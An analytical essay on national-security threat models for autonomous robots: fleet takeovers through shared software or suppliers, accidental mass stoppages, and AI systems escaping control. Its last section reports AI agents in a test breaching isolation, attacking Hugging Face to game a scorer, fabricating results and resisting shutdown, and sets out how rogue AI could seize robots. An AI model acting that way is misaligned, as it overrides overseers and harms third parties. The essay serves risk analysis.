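# Autonomous robots deployed by many states at once: threat models for national security and the control of military force

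## Autonomous robots, command and control, and what a threat model contains

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts in the physical world without a person directing each action. Examples include drones, self-driving vehicles, walking robots and robot boats. Armies use these machines to scout, carry supplies and attack, and businesses use them in factories, warehouses and fields. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, puts the number of robots already in use worldwide in the millions.

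Many states are adopting autonomous robots in the same few years, often from the same suppliers. This creates national security problems that a single robot in a single country would not. An outsider might take control of many robots at once through shared software. AI systems might act through robots against the wishes of everyone with authority over them. A small group might use robots to seize a government, which would once have required loyal soldiers. Rival robot forces might escalate a crisis faster than leaders can follow.

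### Robots, weapons and the loop

The word "robot" implies little autonomy. The definition in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) starts with a built, physical object that can sense its own state or its surroundings. A bomb-disposal vehicle that a soldier steers by camera and joystick fits that description, even though the soldier makes all the decisions. Autonomy also varies by function, so a drone can navigate to a village on its own while a pilot controls the attack.

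An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition follows the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs such weapons in the US armed forces. States had not agreed on a common definition when *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* appeared, though the American one was already common in international debate. The definition excludes autonomous robots that carry no weapon, such as delivery drones, and armed robots that fire only when a soldier presses a button, such as a machine gun on tracks.

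Command and control means the authority, people, procedures and communications that let a state direct and stop its forces. In an ordinary army, an order passes from a political leader through officers to a crew, and an order cancelling it takes the same route. With robots, software and a radio link replace the last part of that route, so designers have to build in a way to stop the robot. For example, the US directive requires that a weapon unable to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended either break off or get more input from the operator.

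Writers on the subject describe the human as "in", "on" or "off" the loop, which is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking.

- In the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has picked. A pilot marks one particular tank, and the drone steers itself through the last stretch after jamming cuts the link. The Department of Defense calls this a semi-autonomous weapon.
- On the loop, the weapon picks and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can halt it. A warship's defences against a salvo of incoming missiles can work this way, because the missiles arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each shot.
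- Off the loop, nobody can step in after launch. In a test that a Ukrainian drone developer says took place around mid-2024, ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

Under the US definitions, a weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous, since it needs no further input to attack. A weapon is semi-autonomous only if the operator chose an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. The same drone, with the same camera and software, can therefore be semi-autonomous when sent to hit particular tanks and autonomous when sent to hit any tank of a given model.

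While the previous version of the directive was in force, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Department of Defense policy. The current directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

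Having a person in the loop is also different from human control, which means a real ability to understand, approve, alter or stop a machine's use of force. Lavender, Israeli software that proposed targets in Gaza, formally left the decision on every strike to people. But press investigations summarised by Vesti.bg (2026) suggest that early in the war a person may have spent only 20 seconds on each target. Israeli experts dispute that account and describe Lavender as an aid to analysts.

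### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a structured account of who could cause harm, what access and capabilities they would have, and what the effect would be. The hijacking of a delivery drone is a simple example of a threat to model.

| Part | Question | The hijacked delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who wants to cause harm? | One person with a grudge against a neighbour |
| Access | How does the actor reach the machine? | A stolen password to the delivery company's control software |
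| Capability | What can the actor then make the machine do? | Fly to an address with its camera on and a small load aboard |
| Effect | What harm follows? | The drone stalks the neighbour, or injures someone in a crash |

Each row is a separate premise, and an objection to any one of them can defeat the whole threat model. If the company's software refuses routes without a matching order, someone with the password can get in but can do very little. If the drone weighs as much as a loaf of bread, the effect is only a nuisance.

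Changing a single row can also make the case far worse. If the password opens the server that sends updates to every drone the company flies, the actor and the machine stay the same, but the harm grows with the size of the fleet. A fleet here means all the robots that take software, updates or orders from the same source.

Vermeer and colleagues instead vary who the attacker is. In their table, an individual with hijacked robots can cause at most one mass-casualty event, organised groups can cause several, and an adversary state can wage general warfare. They assume attackers have help from AGI (artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to do any intellectual task a person can), which the neighbour with the password does not need. They consider only robots turned against the country where they work and explicitly exclude states that build robots and send them to war, so claims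 about that danger need other evidence.

Some dangers have no attacker. The US directive's definition of failure includes coding errors and unforeseen battlefield situations, as well as jamming and enemy infiltration of the supply chain. When there is no attacker, the actor row may list a careless engineer, or an AI system that did something nobody told it to do.

### Three meanings of coordinated deployment

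Coordinated deployment means that many robots in the field act together, fail together or can take commands together, whether or not anyone planned it. The term covers three situations that are easy to confuse.

Simultaneous fielding means that rival states bring robots into service during the same period. Russia and Ukraine are both developing drones that recognise and choose targets without direct human intervention, as 24 Chasa's *Руски дрон с изкуствен интелект сам избрал целта си* reports. No one commands both forces, and they need not share any code. The danger comes from how each force reacts to the other.

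Shared supply is a separate case, in which robots in several states depend on the same software, parts or maker. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine's drone technology had brought it military cooperation agreements with nine countries and negotiations with 15 more, according to PBS's *Russia blasts Zaporizhzhia with glide bombs while Ukrainian drones kill 9*. These partners can buy in different years, and each state would command its own drones, but a flaw in a common product would reach all of them. Enemies can share a supplier too. Investigators in Ukraine found a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, in the wreckage of Russian drones. Nvidia sells it to students and start-ups, among others, and does not sell it to Russia directly, but resellers do, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*.

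Finally, joint action means that many robots carry out one command together. The ten drones in the reported Ukrainian test would be an example. They belonged to one army on one stretch of front, and the test didn't require a rival with a similar force or a foreign customer.

The three can of course coincide. Two hostile alliances might field swarms in the same year, with the same computer inside every drone.

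### How far deployment has gone

In April 2026 Zelensky said that Ukrainian ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions at the front in three months, or roughly 240 a day. Dawat Media 24 reported that he also announced the first capture of an enemy position in the war by unmanned systems alone. He said on 14 April that the defenders had surrendered and that Ukraine had used no infantry and lost nobody. Voice of America noted that he gave no further details, so outsiders have little to check.

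The 22,000 missions show how common ground robots have become but little about how autonomous they are. Some brigades report that robots bring up to 70 percent of their front-line supplies, according to Dawat Media 24, but human operators have so far controlled the machines. Most are therefore remote-controlled vehicles rather than autonomous robots in the strict sense.

In August 2026 the Associated Press reported that ground robots in Ukraine mainly ferry supplies and evacuate people, and that Kyiv's efforts to field armed ones at scale had been limited so far (*Race to rein in killer robots intensifies as AI weapons advance*, Los Angeles Times). Voice of America describes growing use of ground robots in direct combat, and cites media reports from January that a single robot captured three Russian soldiers. Both accounts can be right if the number of armed robots is growing from a small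 base.

The public record shows US intent more clearly than numbers. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that the 2025 National Security Strategy includes a vow that America will dominate autonomous weapons, and that Secretary Pete Hegseth followed it in January 2026 with a memo on speeding up military AI. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing drones to fly alongside crewed fighters. Small Wars Journal presents it as an attempt to automate sensing and coordination while people keep the final decision to use force.

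Evidence on China is thinner still. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* mentions autonomous weapons displayed at a recent military parade. In *Robots Made in America*, his testimony to a US congressional committee, Robbins (2026) says the Chinese army has used robot dogs and other uncrewed ground systems in exercises and assault scenarios. Parades and exercises do not show how many machines a force could send into battle. Robbins heads a trade association that was asking Congress to back American manufacturers, so he had reason to stress Chinese progress.

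His civilian figures are more concrete. China installed about 80 percent of the world's new humanoid robots in 2025. In 2023 it installed 276,288 industrial robots, more than seven times the 37,587 installed in the United States and more than the rest of the world combined. Neither figure measures a force that could move through a city, because most industrial robots are arms bolted to a factory floor and the humanoid figure gives only a share of a market that Vermeer and colleagues still called nascent in September 2025. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review lists cost, energy efficiency, safety and poor training data among the obstacles to wide adoption. The figures do support the view that if humanoids spread, many states may well buy them from Chinese firms.

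### Whether fully autonomous weapons are already in use

On 25 August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross renewed their call for rules on autonomous weapons, and that day's coverage gave conflicting accounts of whether such weapons had been used in battle. Laurent Gisel, who heads the arms unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defined them as weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. "Weapons of this kind already exist," he said in UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls*. *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026) reports that he told journalists they were already in use on the battlefield. The same article says that experts know of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly. The Associated Press wrote that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use.

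Much of the conflict comes from differing definitions. Gisel's wording covers a ship's missile defences, which attack objects under a sailor's supervision. The experts in Larson's article also require full autonomy and a human target. Autonomous Weapons Watch, a monitoring project, applies a stricter standard still. According to Vesti.bg, it found no weapon in routine service by August 2026 that worked alone from detection to strike. It did find that drones that home in by themselves after an operator has chosen the area or general target were in widespread use.

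That leaves a few disputed incidents. A UN report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had autonomously identified and attacked fighters in Libya in 2020. The claim of a Ukrainian test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024 relies on the account of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a drone company. Nobody watched the attack. Piloted drones later found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the testers inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them, according to UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially says it fields no weapons that can select and attack targets without human involvement.

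The evidence is better for a strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, because specialists could examine the wreckage. They found a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna for contact with an operator, 24 Chasa reports. According to The Insider, operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, and onboard AI, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, chose the target on the final stretch. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded, killing three civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who studies these drones, cautions that the technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation, according to Newsbeast.

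The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end. It does not show what target the software was set to find, and the account comes largely from officials of a country at war. Even if the account is entirely accurate, the drone's classification is uncertain. If the petrol station was the target, a person chose it and the drone was semi-autonomous under the US definition. If the instruction was to hit any propane tank in the area, the drone selected its target from a class of objects and counts as an autonomous weapon. Three people died, but the apparent target in either case was a gas tank, so the incident does not contradict the statement that no one has confirmed a machine directly targeting humans.

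### Why governments want robots

The most obvious reason to deploy robots is to reduce casualties. A robot that takes ammunition to a trench under fire spares the soldier who would have carried it, and Zelensky stressed that there were no Ukrainian losses when he announced the captured position. A related reason is the difficulty of recruiting enough soldiers. The Associated Press attributes Kyiv's interest in armed ground robots to the strain on its increasingly outnumbered infantry. Civilian buyers have a similar motive. Vermeer and colleagues note that promoters often describe humanoid robots as an answer to forecast labor shortages.

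Both reasons favour robots in general, including those that a person steers from a bunker. Jamming favours autonomous ones, because a remote-controlled drone is useless once the enemy jams its radio signal, whereas one that can recognise a target may finish the attack alone. According to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. Ukraine has made a similar claim about drones that struck Russian aircraft, according to the headline of the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. A shortage of people eventually favours autonomy too, since robots that each need an operator save lives but do little to reduce the number of people an army needs.

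According to Vesti.bg, the United States and its allies have also argued at the UN that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths, because machines do not panic or tire and may strike more precisely than a soldier under stress. The Zaporizhzhia drone hit the wrong target, which is some evidence against that view, but a single experimental weapon is not enough to settle the question.

Fear of rivals is another pressure towards autonomy. British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, and one of them told the Financial Times, as quoted by Semafor, that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Small Wars Journal observes that disputed claims can change doctrine and procurement well before anyone settles the facts, so the reported test near Chasiv Yar may push other armies towards autonomy even if it never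 happened as Kokhanovskyy described.

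## How one attacker could take over many robots at once

In a fleet takeover, an outsider seizes control of many robots through something they share, such as an update server, a built-in key or a supplier. Breaking into robots one at a time is slow because the attacker has to repeat most of the work for each machine. When ten thousand robots share a weakness, nearly all the work goes into finding it, and taking over each robot after the first takes very little extra effort.

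Many robots can also fail at the same time by accident. For example, a faulty update might stop every driverless taxi in a fleet. This is a common-mode failure, in which many machines fail together because they share a part, program or service. Drivers stuck behind the taxis may not be able to tell the accident from an attack, but nobody has gained control of the taxis. The accident is evidence that the machines share a weak point. It would take separate evidence to show that an attacker could reach that weak point and make the machines do more than stop.

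### RAND's argument

Vermeer and colleagues argue that an adversary could use hijacked robots to attack the United States from inside. Their argument has four premises, and the worst outcomes could happen only if all four are true.

Vermeer and colleagues add up the growing numbers of mobile robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, and get a total far larger than the US federal workforce, including soldiers. They worry that there will be far more robots than officials can oversee. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because officials don't supervise robots one by one and the total counts a small drone the same as a lorry.

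Because robots share software, a capable attacker could exploit one weakness in many of them. The RAND paper warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an enemy. The rest of its argument depends heavily on robots sharing the same code, but it gives no figures for how many do.

AI lets one attacker do the work of many, since it could help find the weakness and then direct the robots. Directing them matters as much as breaking in, because a person with a thousand hijacked robots and no AI can only steer one of them or send them all the same crude order. Vermeer and colleagues are discussing AGI here. They note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has projected AGI before 2030, that surveys of AI researchers suggest it may be further off, and that experts have reached no consensus.

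An attacker can do more kinds of harm with a general-purpose robot than with a specialized one. A hacked Roomba vacuum cleaner can do much less damage than a hacked humanoid. A hacked self-driving car can block a road or cause a collision. A hacked robot with legs, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run an advanced AI could do much of what a human saboteur can do.

Together, these premises lead to what Vermeer and colleagues call a robotics insider threat. Their main example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which hijacked robots and drones strike fuel storage while hijacked vehicles and locomotives block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Americans would then stop trusting their robots, perhaps when too few people still knew how to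 do the repairs themselves. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a later RAND crisis exercise that used a "robot insurgency".

The paper's table covers lesser harms as well as the worst cases mentioned earlier:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Stalking and extortion | Lone or occasional assaults | A mass-casualty event | None listed |
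| Organised group | Stalking and threats against opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| Adversary state | Stalking and threats against leaders, officials and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency | General warfare |

The empty cell is hard to reconcile with the premise about shared software. If one flaw gives access to a whole fleet, a single person who finds it can reach as many robots as a state can. A state would still have more explosives, know more about targets and be better able to keep a campaign going for months. AGI might supply the planning but not the explosives. So the cell should stay empty only if robots can't do catastrophic harm with what they already carry, which is plausible for vacuum cleaners but much less so for a few hundred thousand cars.

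Here "general warfare" means attacks through robots already working in the country, such as a Chinese-made robot dog that an American police department has bought, because the paper leaves out robots that an enemy sends into battle.

### What sharing does to the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that a million robots run on one platform, with the same software and servers, and that attackers have a 1 percent chance of compromising it in any year. Because the robots share that platform, the attackers have a 1 percent chance each year of taking over all million.

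Now suppose the robots are divided among ten platforms of 100,000 each. Every platform has the same 1 percent risk, and the break-ins are independent, so breaking into one platform doesn't make breaking into the others more likely. The chance of losing all ten in a year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is negligible. The chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent.

Finally, suppose all ten platforms share one component, such as an update tool, that has its own 1 percent chance of compromise and would give an attacker control of every machine that uses it. The risk of losing control of all the machines returns to about 1 percent.

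| Arrangement | Chance of losing every robot | Chance of losing at least one platform | Average number of robots lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One platform | 1% | 1% | 10,000 |
| Ten independent platforms | 10⁻²⁰ | 9.6% | 10,000 |
| Ten platforms with a shared component | About 1% | 10.5% | 19,900 |

Splitting the robots among independent platforms does not change the average loss, but it replaces a rare total loss with more frequent partial ones. Whether that is better depends on how harm grows with the number of robots hijacked. If 100,000 hijacked cars are enough to paralyse a country, splitting makes paralysis almost ten times more likely, but it helps greatly if the main danger is that every police force and hospital will be busy on the same day. Using separate platforms also lets countries send help to whichever one is in trouble, which may be impossible if they all bought the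 same platform and are attacked at once.

Even a shared component with only a 0.1 percent chance of compromise would make total loss 10¹⁷ times more likely than in the independent case. The number of brands is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless someone also checks whether their robots share components.

Platforms that share no components can still fail together if they face the same attacker. Suppose that in one year out of 90, on average, someone acquires an AI tool so good at finding flaws that each platform has a 90 percent chance of being taken over, and that in all other years the platforms are safe. Each platform's average risk is still 1 percent a year, but the chance of losing all ten in a given year is now about 0.4 percent, compared with 10⁻²⁰ if the failures were independent. RAND's premise about AI matters most here, because a strong enough attacker makes separate fleets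 likely to fall together, almost as if they were one.

### Weaknesses in robots already on sale

Nobody has measured the yearly risk for any platform. The available evidence is a handful of cases in which researchers or customers found a way to gain unauthorized access.

*One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and found that the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes.

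The weakness was that the server didn't properly check which robots a user was authorised to reach. Azdoufal reported it to the technology site The Verge and did not exploit it. However, DJI says in a statement quoted by DroneDJ (2026) that it found the problem itself during a routine review in late January, before two independent researchers reported it, and that some of its power stations had the same flaw. DJI describes the issue as "resolved" in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* notes that some concerns remained after the update, including video feeds that opened without a security PIN, and mentions a reported reward of $30,000 for Azdoufal.

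This case is good evidence for the premise about shared software, since reaching 24 countries took no more effort than reaching one. It is weaker evidence about AI. Lichtenberg writes that AI coding tools make such discoveries easier for people with less technical knowledge, but Azdoufal was an engineer and might have managed without them. The case also provides little evidence about physical harm, because a vacuum cleaner can spy on people but can hardly injure them.

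On 20 September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in two four-legged and two humanoid robot models made by the Chinese company Unitree. The Bluetooth feature that helps owners connect the robots to Wi-Fi relied on secret keys that were the same in every machine. An attacker within range could gain complete control of a robot. That robot could then find and infect others nearby without human help, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025).

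An infection that spreads between robots over Bluetooth needs no central server, which makes it harder to shut off. It would move quickly through a warehouse full of Unitree robots, but Bluetooth's range is short, so it would need another route to reach a second city. Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only restarted a robot. The "army of robots" Makris warned about was his prediction of what an attacker could build.

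Unitree was slow to respond. The researchers first contacted the company in May, and it stopped answering them in July. On 29 September, nine days after they went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future". Makris had also tried to warn police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing one of the affected models, but got no answer.

Makris and Finisterre then studied Unitree's G1 humanoid with Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics. The study covers the same Bluetooth flaw, but it is not independent confirmation because Makris and Finisterre also worked on the original disclosure. Its main new finding, from ten minutes of recorded traffic, is that a G1 sent a report to servers in China every 300 seconds without notifying the operator (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025, in *Cybersecurity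 AI*). The reports described the robot's battery, joints, orientation and running software.

The study also calls the G1 a "trojan horse" for surveillance, a stronger claim than the recording supports. The robot's microphones, cameras and laser scanners are connected to its internal network, but the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't confirm it was sending what those sensors picked up. They also measured about one megabit per second going to the main server, thousands of times more than a 4.6-kilobyte report every five minutes would need. They don't explain whether that figure describes short bursts or whether other data was leaving the robot too.

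A second experiment is more relevant to fleet takeover. The researchers installed an AI security agent on the robot and had it look for ways into the manufacturer's servers, because whoever controls those servers could control many robots. The agent mapped the connections and prepared possible attacks. The servers refused an anonymous login, and the researchers went no further for ethical reasons. The study therefore describes a possible route from one robot to the fleet but did not demonstrate a takeover.

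Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless rate the G1's security as the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison table lists the G1 as having no hardcoded secrets, which contradicts their own finding about identical keys. If their overall rating is right, less-studied robots are probably less secure. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to get.

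### Fleets that stopped by accident

At around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026).

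Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day. China then stopped issuing new licences for self-driving vehicles, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. It gradually resumed issuing them after a national review that ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). The Chinese trade outlet FintecDaily (2026) reported that people could again call a Baidu taxi in some outer districts of Wuhan by August, but that in September the company had still not published the cause of the outage.

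No cause has been published, so outsiders don't know which shared feature of the cars failed. An industry insider cited by FintecDaily suspects that something unexpected triggered a safety check that stops a car when its system has low confidence. If so, each car worked as designed, and the trouble came from all of them stopping on the same evening. Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept running, much as independent platforms should, but the licence freeze that followed affected them too.

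A stoppage in San Francisco three months earlier has a better documented cause. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, and robotaxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights on. The cars could handle dead signals and got through more than 7,000 that day. But they sometimes asked a remote human helper for confirmation, and the blackout produced so many requests at once that the replies came late, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo suspended its service and resumed it a day later.

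In this case, the Waymo cars shared a team of remote helpers. Such helpers make robots safer when one car is confused, but a fleet that depends on them can stall when every car is confused at once. An attacker might cause some of the same disruption without breaking into any of the cars.

### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

A manufacturer doesn't need to break in, because customers expect it to send updates. On the G1, one program handles both updates and incoming commands, according to Mayoral-Vilches's longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025). A company that can repair a robot remotely can usually also change what the robot does. A government that can compel the company may gain the same power over the robots of every customer abroad. In such a takeover, the maker is the outsider, because the owners never authorized it to turn their robots against anyone.

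Vermeer and colleagues expect the risks to grow if Chinese firms become the main suppliers of robots to the United States, because China could then use them for espionage, sabotage and cyberattacks. Matthew Malchano, the security officer of the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, made a similar case to a congressional subcommittee in March 2026, testifying that tampering by the manufacturer can be "practically impossible to rule out" (Malchano, 2026). He listed five American police and public safety agencies that had recently adopted Chinese robot dogs, and said that Unitree had overtaken his company among university buyers within 12 to 18 months. He also said that other companies sell Unitree machines under their own names. A buyer who chooses two different brands may therefore get the same platform from both.

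At the same hearing, Fenkell (2026), who heads policy at the AI company Scale AI, pointed to training data, which robots can share and buyers can't see. Robots learn from recordings of physical tasks, and Scale estimates internally that China owns roughly 90 percent of the commercial market for such data. Fenkell warned that tampered data could introduce weaknesses into American robots as well. A supplier might even build in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the robot's apparent master.

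Both witnesses had a commercial interest, since Boston Dynamics competes with Unitree and Scale competes with Chinese data firms. Malchano conceded that existing studies are "one-off" and that he knew of no comprehensive government-led one. The flaws don't prove intent either. Makris wondered whether Unitree was adding such weaknesses deliberately or was just sloppy, and considered both equally bad, but the difference matters when judging a government's plans. Keys that are identical in every robot make a poor secret weapon, because anyone who extracts them from one machine can use them against the rest, including machines in China.

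The Waymo stoppage also shows that an American fleet can fail all at once. Replacing Chinese robots with a single American or European model would end the Chinese government's access, but the robots would still share a weak point. For a country that makes no robots of its own, the switch would also give that access to a different foreign government.

I find the argument from supplier access stronger than the argument from discovered flaws. But none of these sources reports a case of Beijing using exported robots this way, so the argument rests on what China could legally order and might want in a crisis. More is at stake as Baidu's robotaxi service expands. It covers 28 cities worldwide, according to FintecDaily, and began road tests in London with Uber and Lyft in July 2026, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026). If those cars rely on the same servers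 as the ones in Wuhan, one fault could stop taxis in several countries at the same time. Baidu has not disclosed enough about the Wuhan fault for outsiders to judge this risk.

### How much the objections remove

Differences between fleets make RAND's largest scenario much less likely. The attack on the ports needs drones, road vehicles and locomotives, which are unlikely to share one platform. If taking over each has an independent 1 percent chance in a given year, the chance of all three is one in a million, and the attacker would still have to make them act at the same hour. The scenario becomes likely enough to plan for only if the platforms share a component or if AI makes the attacker capable enough to compromise them all. These differences don't rule out smaller attacks. The Unitree flaw affected several models with different bodies, and someone who wants to jam a city's roads needs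 only one fleet of cars.

Today's humanoid robots are also clumsy. Lichtenberg reports that Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of Roomba maker iRobot, has dismissed the vision of a future run on humanoids as "pure fantasy thinking" because he expects current designs never to learn dexterity. According to Malchano, 49 Unitree humanoids vaulted and fenced beside child performers at a Chinese Spring Festival show in 2026. But a rehearsed routine requires little of the skill needed for sabotage in an unfamiliar building. Brooks's point is a strong reason to doubt a humanoid insurgency in the near future, but it doesn't apply to cars and drones, which can do harm without dexterity.

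Robots also need charging, and owners usually control the chargers, so a hijacked fleet would run down unless the attacker could keep it powered. That limits a long campaign more than a short attack. Robots that run out of charge may still cause disruption. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

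Vermeer and colleagues at RAND themselves raise the last objection. They think the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most contexts, and that existing security practice, "if properly applied", could mitigate those risks. They make an exception for robots that combine AGI with high mobility, dexterous hands and powerful onboard computers, and propose extra safeguards for these, including bans in some settings. None of the robots in the cases above is of that kind, so by RAND's reasoning ordinary security should have been enough for all of them.

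The vacuum and Unitree cases are discouraging evidence of this. Checking that a user owns the robot he is trying to reach and giving each machine its own keys are routine, but DJI and Unitree sold their robots without getting these measures right. Unitree's customers were still waiting for the full set of fixes more than four months after the first warning.

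## AI systems acting on their own through robots

A loss of control occurs when AI systems act against the wishes of everyone entitled to direct them and nobody can readily stop them. A warehouse robot that drives into a shelf does not meet this definition, because a worker can switch it off. An army's attack drone that is carrying out its commander's orders does not meet it either, even if nobody can stop it. A loss of control becomes a physical danger when the systems command machines that can block a road, injure someone or build more machines.

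From the street, a loss of control could look the same as a fleet takeover, because in both cases robots all over a city stop obeying their owners. But a person or a government directs a fleet takeover, whereas in a loss of control the orders come from AI systems that no person is directing.

Whether hijackers or an AI acting on its own controls the robots changes whom a government should fight and whom it should work with. Hijackers have something to lose, so a government can arrest them, threaten them or bargain with them. Threats are much less certain to work on an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself. China is the enemy if it has hijacked American robots, but it is probably a victim too if AI agents have escaped a Chinese company's control. In that case, the company's engineers may understand the agents better than anyone in Washington does.

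Some cases would involve both human adversaries and AI systems acting on their own. An attacker might use AI agents to hijack a fleet and then find that the agents ignored him too. An AI system might also find human allies. AI 2027, a fictional forecast published in 2025, describes an AI system that secretly pursues its own aims. In their notes to it, Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of its authors, explain that the defence officials in the story worry less about what a rogue AI could do alone than about what it could do with America's adversaries. They compare such an alliance to that of Cortés, who destroyed the Aztec capital with armies made up mostly of native allies.

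### The argument in four premises

The argument that AI systems could escape control through robots goes as follows:

1. Capable AI agents come to pursue aims that nobody authorised.
2. Those agents get command of robots and other machines.
3. The machines are enough to keep people from shutting the agents down.
4. Governments respond too slowly to stop this while they still can.

Each premise matters only if the ones before it are true, so the conclusion can't be more likely than the least likely premise. If each had a 50 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true would be about 6 percent. The third and fourth premises also affect each other, since robots that can hold off a shutdown for a day are enough against a government that needs a week, but not against one that needs an hour.

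### Aims that nobody authorised

Developers train AI agents partly by rewarding results, so an agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them by any means available, including ones its developers would forbid. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a reason such an agent might also seek power. In their story, the AI tries to survive and gain resources, much as corporations and bureaucracies do, because both help it achieve its other goals.

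In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

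This is strong evidence that AI agents can pursue an aim nobody gave them, and that hundreds of them can do so together. METR has also recorded 44 cases of agents defying their users' wishes, escaping from tests or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The attack is weaker evidence about robots. It suggests how agents might gain control of them, since agents that can break into one company's servers might also break into the servers a robot maker uses to command its fleet. But it doesn't show what the agents could do with the robots afterwards. When a hack fails, another agent can try again within minutes, but a robot that misjudges a staircase may be out of action for good. A company can also start thousands of agents in a day, whereas someone has to build each robot. The agents in the attack wanted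 a better test score, a narrow aim that gave them little use for a robot and no reason to hold a building against the police.

Several research groups have tested whether AI systems resist being switched off. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes interfered with its own shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a mundane explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance in an earlier, purely digital Palisade test. The model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task, and it stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority.

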